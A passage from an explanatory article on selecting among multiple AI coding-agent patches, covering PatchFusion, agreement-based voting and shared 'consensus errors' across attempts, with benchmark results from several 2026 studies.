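| Pick a patch at random | 388 | 212 |
| Ask an AI judge to pick | 396 | 214 |
| Pick the patch most similar to the others | 403 | 219 |
| PatchFusion without the last step | 421 | 230 |
| Full PatchFusion | 426 | 236 |
| Oracle selection | 443 | 263 |

The AI judge did much worse when Yang and colleagues asked it to write a combined patch instead of picking an existing one. It solved 317 and 183 bugs, partly because many of its patches had an invalid format.

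These results come from different systems, whose mistakes are likely to vary more than those of one model. Yang and colleagues also tested PatchFusion on ten attempts by a single model at each of 371 Java bugs. Its choice passed the available tests for 87 bugs, compared with 47 for a random choice. But as the number of attempts rose from two to ten, more bugs had a correct patch among the attempts, and the share of those bugs that PatchFusion solved fell from 68% to 58%.

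Other work on repeated attempts by one model has found smaller gains. In *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026) used models that send each piece of text through a few of many internal sub-networks. They chose among four attempts by comparing which sub-networks each had used for the least predictable parts of its patch. This raised the average share of solved bugs from 44.9% to 48.2%. Comparing the text of the patches instead gave 48.0%, so the internal data added almost nothing. In *Coherence Collapse* (2026), using agreement between parallel attempts gained 3.0 points with GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08).

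Chen and colleagues also found that agreement between separate attempts is more informative than agreement between possible next steps in the same attempt. Next steps follow from the same earlier work, so they may agree because they share its mistakes. Separate attempts can examine different files and run different tests before reaching the same fix.

Choosing by agreement can favour common attempts for reasons unrelated to quality. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* reports that majority voting often rejected patches that included useful tests. Test code varies more than the fix, so these patches formed smaller groups and lost to patches without tests. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem in PatchFusion. They examined 42 bugs for which it had picked the right group of patches but the wrong patch before its last step. For 38 of them, a correct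 patch was less typical of the attempts than the one it picked.

The most serious weakness arises when most attempts share an error. If three of eight attempts contain the same correct fix, that fix wins when the other five make different mistakes but loses when all five misread the instructions in the same way. *EGSS* (2026) calls this a consensus error.

Such errors are common on difficult tasks. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) had GPT-5 make five attempts at each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On 19 tasks, all five of GPT-5's patches failed. These patches were much more alike than failed patches on tasks where the results varied, because the agent often repeated the same wrong fix. Strong agreement on these tasks would have made a wrong patch look safer.

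*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term *shared-error floor* for the probability that every model gives the same wrong answer. Measures of agreement can't detect these cases, and no selection rule can correct them if every attempt is wrong. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), which used questions rather than coding tasks, the correct answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of the cases where the majority was wrong.

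Using different agents reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 programs on a million random inputs. Agents had written the programs from one specification, using different models and programming languages. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131 times. If the programs' errors had been independent, three-way votes would have failed less than once on average. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, so a buyer might prevent more of them by clarifying the instructions than by adding votes.
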